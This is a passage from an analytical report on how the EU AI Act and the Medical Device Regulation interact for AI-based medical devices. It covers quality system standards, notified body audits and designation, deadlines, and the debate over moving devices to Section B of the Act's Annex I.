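Radiologists then use the new version on scans from both groups of hospitals, following the instructions for use. The validation report shows whether the software works as intended when they use it. Because the software is a medical device, the company also updates the clinical evaluation report that the MDR requires.

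Before release, the company updates the technical documentation and the instructions for use. A manager signs the release record, and a version record links the new software to its model, its training data and the hospitals that receive it. If the change needs the notified body's approval, the company also waits for that approval. After release, it amends the monitoring plan to track the four new hospitals separately, and the next monitoring report shows whether the retraining worked.

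A good device maker would have produced most of these records without the AI Act. For this change, the Act adds the detailed dataset record, the entries on discrimination and the assessment of whether the modification is substantial. The extra work is small for a company that already retrains its models carefully, but considerable for one that collects data informally.

### Why an ISO 13485 certificate is not enough

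An ISO 13485 certificate is good evidence on matters that the standard shares with Article 17, such as document control and design verification. It doesn't show how a company labels scans or whether its risk file covers discrimination, because the auditor has no reason to check either.

An EN ISO 13485 certificate also creates no presumption of conformity with Article 17, because the Commission cited the standard under the MDR, and a citation under one law creates no presumption under another. Both EN ISO 13485 and EN 18286 are voluntary, but a device maker that wants the presumption for Article 17 has to follow EN 18286.

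EN 18286 covers the provider's quality system and only a few other duties. A company can follow it fully and still sell a model that is not accurate enough to comply with the Act. The standards for accuracy, data quality and the other product requirements are still in development.

Device makers therefore have to work with two quality standards from different committees, with no official table connecting them. The European Union responded to this kind of problem in the Digital Omnibus, which amended Article 40(2) to instruct the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product laws together. For devices, a European annex to EN ISO 13485 could add the missing AI requirements, much as the 2021 amendment added an assessment against the MDR. But EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years from request to citation. At that pace, a joint standard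 requested at the end of 2026 would be cited in 2030, well after the AI Act's duties start to apply to devices in August 2028.

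## One audit under two laws, 2024 to December 2026

An AI-based device falls under two laws but needs only one conformity assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the maker of the nodule software follows the MDR procedure, and its notified body checks the AI requirements as part of that procedure. These requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Question 27 of MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance of June 2025, confirmed this.

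The 2024 text of Article 43(3) did not mention Article 17, which is in Section 3. Notified bodies had a clear instruction to check the software's accuracy, but none to check whether the company's quality system complied with Article 17. The European Union added an assessment of that system to the procedure in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus.

This change gives auditors new work, although Recital 18 of the Omnibus calls it a technical correction. They will have to examine how a company labels its scans and handles the risk of discrimination.

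### What the notified body can do

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out a complete assessment procedure, mainly for biometric systems. Article 43(3) applies selected points of that procedure to products such as medical devices.

| Point of Annex VII | What the notified body can do | In Article 43(3) since |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assess the quality system against Article 17, give a reasoned decision and examine later changes to the system | 2026 |
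| 4.3 | Examine the technical documentation and, where relevant, the training, validation and testing data | 2024 |
| 4.4 | Demand further evidence or tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory | 2024 |
| 4.5 | Obtain access to the model and its parameters, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed | 2024 |
| 4.6, fifth paragraph | Refuse a system because of its training data, with reasons; the provider must retrain it before applying again | 2024 |
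| 5 | Visit the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, and carry out periodic audits | 2026 |

Article 43(3) leaves out the rest of point 4.6, which provides for a separate AI Act certificate for the technical documentation, so device makers do not need one. Point 5 allows extra tests during surveillance, but only of systems that have this certificate, so it is doubtful whether that power extends to devices. The notified body can still use its testing powers under the MDR.

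Suppose the company applies for certification of a new version of the nodule software. It submits the usual MDR application, with one technical file covering both laws, plus a list of the AI systems under its quality system and the documentation for the thirteen points of Article 17.

During the visit, an auditor reviews the records of the retraining on scans from the four new hospitals. The change request, test plan and release record are in order. The auditor then asks what happens when two radiologists disagree about a scan. Staff have settled such cases by email, and no procedure covers them. The company has to write one and check whether the informal decisions introduced errors into the training data.

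Meanwhile, another assessor reads the technical file and finds that the test data include few women under 50. The notified body asks for a further test on scans from this group. If the body finds the company's tests inadequate, it runs its own. It could ask for the model's parameters only if the data and tests did not show whether the model meets the Act's requirements. If the training data break the Act's rules, the company has to retrain the model before applying again.

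If all goes well, the notified body issues the MDR certificate and gives its decision on the Article 17 quality system. The company signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws. The yearly MDR surveillance audit can then cover the AI procedures too.

A notified body that can access data and run tests depends less on the maker's documents. An assessor who examines the scans may notice that the test set is too easy, which would not be clear from even a well-kept test report.

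It is unclear whether notified bodies may still sample the files of devices that contain AI. The MDR allows sampling for many devices, but point 3 of Annex VII of the AI Act requires the maker to submit the file of every AI system under the quality system. Sampling is probably still allowed, because Article 43(3) keeps the device procedure. The Omnibus confirms that this procedure also applies to software that is both a device and a system on the Annex III list, such as a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It does not specify whether the duties for such software begin on 2 December 2027, as for Annex III systems, or on 2 August 2028, as for products.

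### Who may carry out the audit

Notified bodies need a designation for each law they work under. By 2025, about 50 had one under the MDR. The AI Act requires its own designation, but Article 43(3) lets notified bodies assess AI using their existing device designation under certain conditions.

The authorities must already have checked that the body meets the requirements in four paragraphs of the AI Act's Article 31 as part of the device designation. Two concern independence, and include a ban on consultancy that could conflict with the body's judgement. The other two concern integrity and competence, and require permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements. Most MDR designations are older than the AI Act, so their assessors cannot have applied these paragraphs directly. Authorities will have to decide whether an earlier check of software expertise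 is enough.

These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, their interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. Article 43(3) sets the application deadline but no end date for the power.

The difference matters because the AI Act's duties for devices start on 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, the interim power ends six months before those duties start, and so serves only companies that want an early assessment. If the article's wording prevails, a body that has applied on time can continue while it waits for a decision.

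A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the longer period is the better reading. That reading is not certain, because under the new Annex XIV only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out its assessments. The interim power also expressly covers only the requirements in Section 2, although Article 17 is now part of the same assessment. A cautious notified body will therefore want its designation before August 2028.

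Annex XIV also lists the codes that define what a designated body may assess. To assess the nodule software, a body would need AIP 0111, for AI under the MDR, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. If the company added a generative model that drafts radiology reports, the body would probably also need AIH 0301.

The Omnibus allows a single application and a unified assessment for designation under both laws, but only where the device law also provides for them. The MDR as adopted in 2017 does not. Until that changes, a device notified body has to apply separately for designation under the AI Act, though it may reuse documents and certificates from its device designation. One AI Act designation then covers all the Section A product laws under which the body works.

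### Whether there is enough time

Team-NB, the association of device notified bodies, expected designation to begin perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about 18 months before the duties apply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Article 43(3) enters into force |
| Early 2027 | AI Act designation begins, on Team-NB's estimate |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and product law duties |
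| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties product laws can limit |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for AI in devices apply |

The MDR is a discouraging precedent. Notified bodies could apply for designation from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, about 14 months later. At that pace, a body that applied in February 2027 would be designated in April 2028, but one that waited for the January 2028 deadline would still lack designation when the duties began. AI Act designation may go faster, since the authorities already know the applicants, but they have to assess expertise that is new to many of them.

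Device makers also need time for certification, which under the MDR took 13 to 18 months on average in a 2022 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe. The time limits that apply from February 2027 add up to 260 days if the steps follow one another, not counting pauses. On that schedule, a company with a new device would have to apply by mid-November 2027 to be ready for August 2028. If certification took 18 months, the company would have to apply in February 2027, about when the first notified bodies could seek designation.

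Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market before 2 August 2028 is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to recital 39, selling a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The company could therefore launch the nodule software in July 2028 and keep selling it without an AI Act assessment.

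This will spread the work of notified bodies over several years, but it also rewards companies for launching early and postponing improvements. A maker that knows its model misses nodules in women might hesitate to redesign it if the redesign triggered a full assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. This deadline could affect software sold to public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

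### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The combined audit depends on the MDR and IVDR being listed in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, which means the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in devices. For products covered by the laws in Section B, most of the Act, including Articles 17 and 43, does not apply under Article 2(2), and the EU is supposed to write AI requirements into those laws instead.

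The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. The move is one article in a wider reform of both laws. European Parliament Research traces the reform to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules.

The proposal would also loosen device audits. *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, warns that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other checks. The warning deserves attention after the PIP breast implant scandal, although the association's members earn money from audits. A move to Section B would remove the AI Act's checks on quality systems while the MDR's own checks became lighter.

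Parliament wanted to go further in the separate negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, where its committees proposed deleting Section A and moving medical devices to Section B. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In the deal of May 2026, Parliament and the Council moved only machinery. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and the dispute continued in the negotiations on the MDR reform.

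### The arguments over device AI

Device makers want one set of rules, and MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer. Its maker already has to show clinical validity, follow the product on the market and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without adding a useful safety check. It says Section B would keep the same oversight and apply it coherently within device law.

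The association is right that device law covers much of what the AI Act requires, and that patients face the risks of the whole device. But Article 43(3) already avoids a separate procedure. The extra burden under Section A comes from additional requirements, a second designation for notified bodies and the need to interpret two laws. Some of the additional requirements, such as the rules on training data, cover matters that device law does not.

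Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health policy, opposes the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written before Parliament's vote in March. It argues that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. This fairly describes the effect under the AI Act but understates the role of device law, under which the nodule software would still need a clinical evaluation and a notified body.

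In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against using the MDR reform as a pretext for a "sector exit" for medical devices. Team-NB, whose members also carry out device audits, is less worried and expects the requirements to be the same in substance in either section.

Team-NB's view is reasonable if the EU copies all the relevant duties into device law, but Section B does not guarantee that. Under Recital 27 of the Omnibus, the product laws in Section B should incorporate, "in due course", requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 17 is not among them. The nodule software could therefore be subject to equivalent rules on accuracy and data without its maker having to run the AI procedures that keep the software compliant after each retraining.

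Timing is the other difficulty. The German Medical Association (2026) does not reject the move but wants it to take effect only after specific rules for AI devices are in force. Otherwise, it warns, neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacements would apply for a period. This is the most convincing proposal in the dispute, because it would protect patients if the new rules were late and add little burden for device makers if they arrived on time.

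### How machinery law takes over Article 17

The machinery compromise shows how such a transfer can work. The Omnibus moves machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. The new requirements must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act's Chapter III, Article 17, and the articles on keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's duties for products begin.

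The rules for civil aviation, which is also in Section B, are weaker. They require the Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI, but they do not mention Article 17. A move to Section B can therefore keep or drop the quality system duty, depending on the instructions that come with the move.

Until the machinery regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can use those cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the regulation's new requirements. EN 18286 could therefore support a robot maker's quality system duties, even though Article 17 no longer applies to the company directly.

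The solution is imperfect because Annex III of the machinery regulation lists health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines, and a duty to name who is responsible for data management does not fit easily among them. The list of quality system duties in Article 10(9) of the MDR would be a better place for it. Lawmakers could add data management there and widen the point on risk management to include fundamental rights.

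### Limiting duties within Section A

Article 2(13) offers a narrower way to remove duplication while devices stay in Section A. It lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product law already imposes matching duties, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission's delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027, must specify the AI systems and duties affected, and the conditions and extent of each limit.

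The Article 17 points that closely match the MDR, such as the compliance strategy and communication with authorities, are the obvious candidates for a single assessment. A notified body that had approved these procedures under the MDR would not have to assess them again. Data management is a poor candidate because the MDR has no equivalent. Risk management could qualify in part, for harm to health but not for discrimination.

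The savings would probably be modest, since device makers may already keep both sets of procedures in one quality system. They would gain certainty about which procedures auditors still have to check against the AI Act. That certainty may come late, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the duties apply.

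### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the MDR reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The same day, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Together, these reports suggest that the plan to take device AI out of the Act's direct scope survived in some form.

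The committee cannot make the move alone, because Parliament and the Council have to agree on the same text. In May the Council accepted the move for machinery but not for devices, so it evidently did not consider the move for devices urgent enough to include in the Omnibus. That decision is weak evidence that the Council opposes the move in principle, because ministers may have preferred to settle the question in the device reform.

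Until the two institutions agree, notified bodies have to prepare for an AI Act designation that they may never need for devices. If the move took effect before August 2028, the combined audit under Article 43(3) would never become compulsory for device makers, and any limits under Article 2(13) would serve no purpose for them. Makers have less reason to wait. The nodule company needs sound records of its training data to retrain its software safely under either section, and would probably need most of the same procedures if the EU wrote the AI requirements into the MDR.
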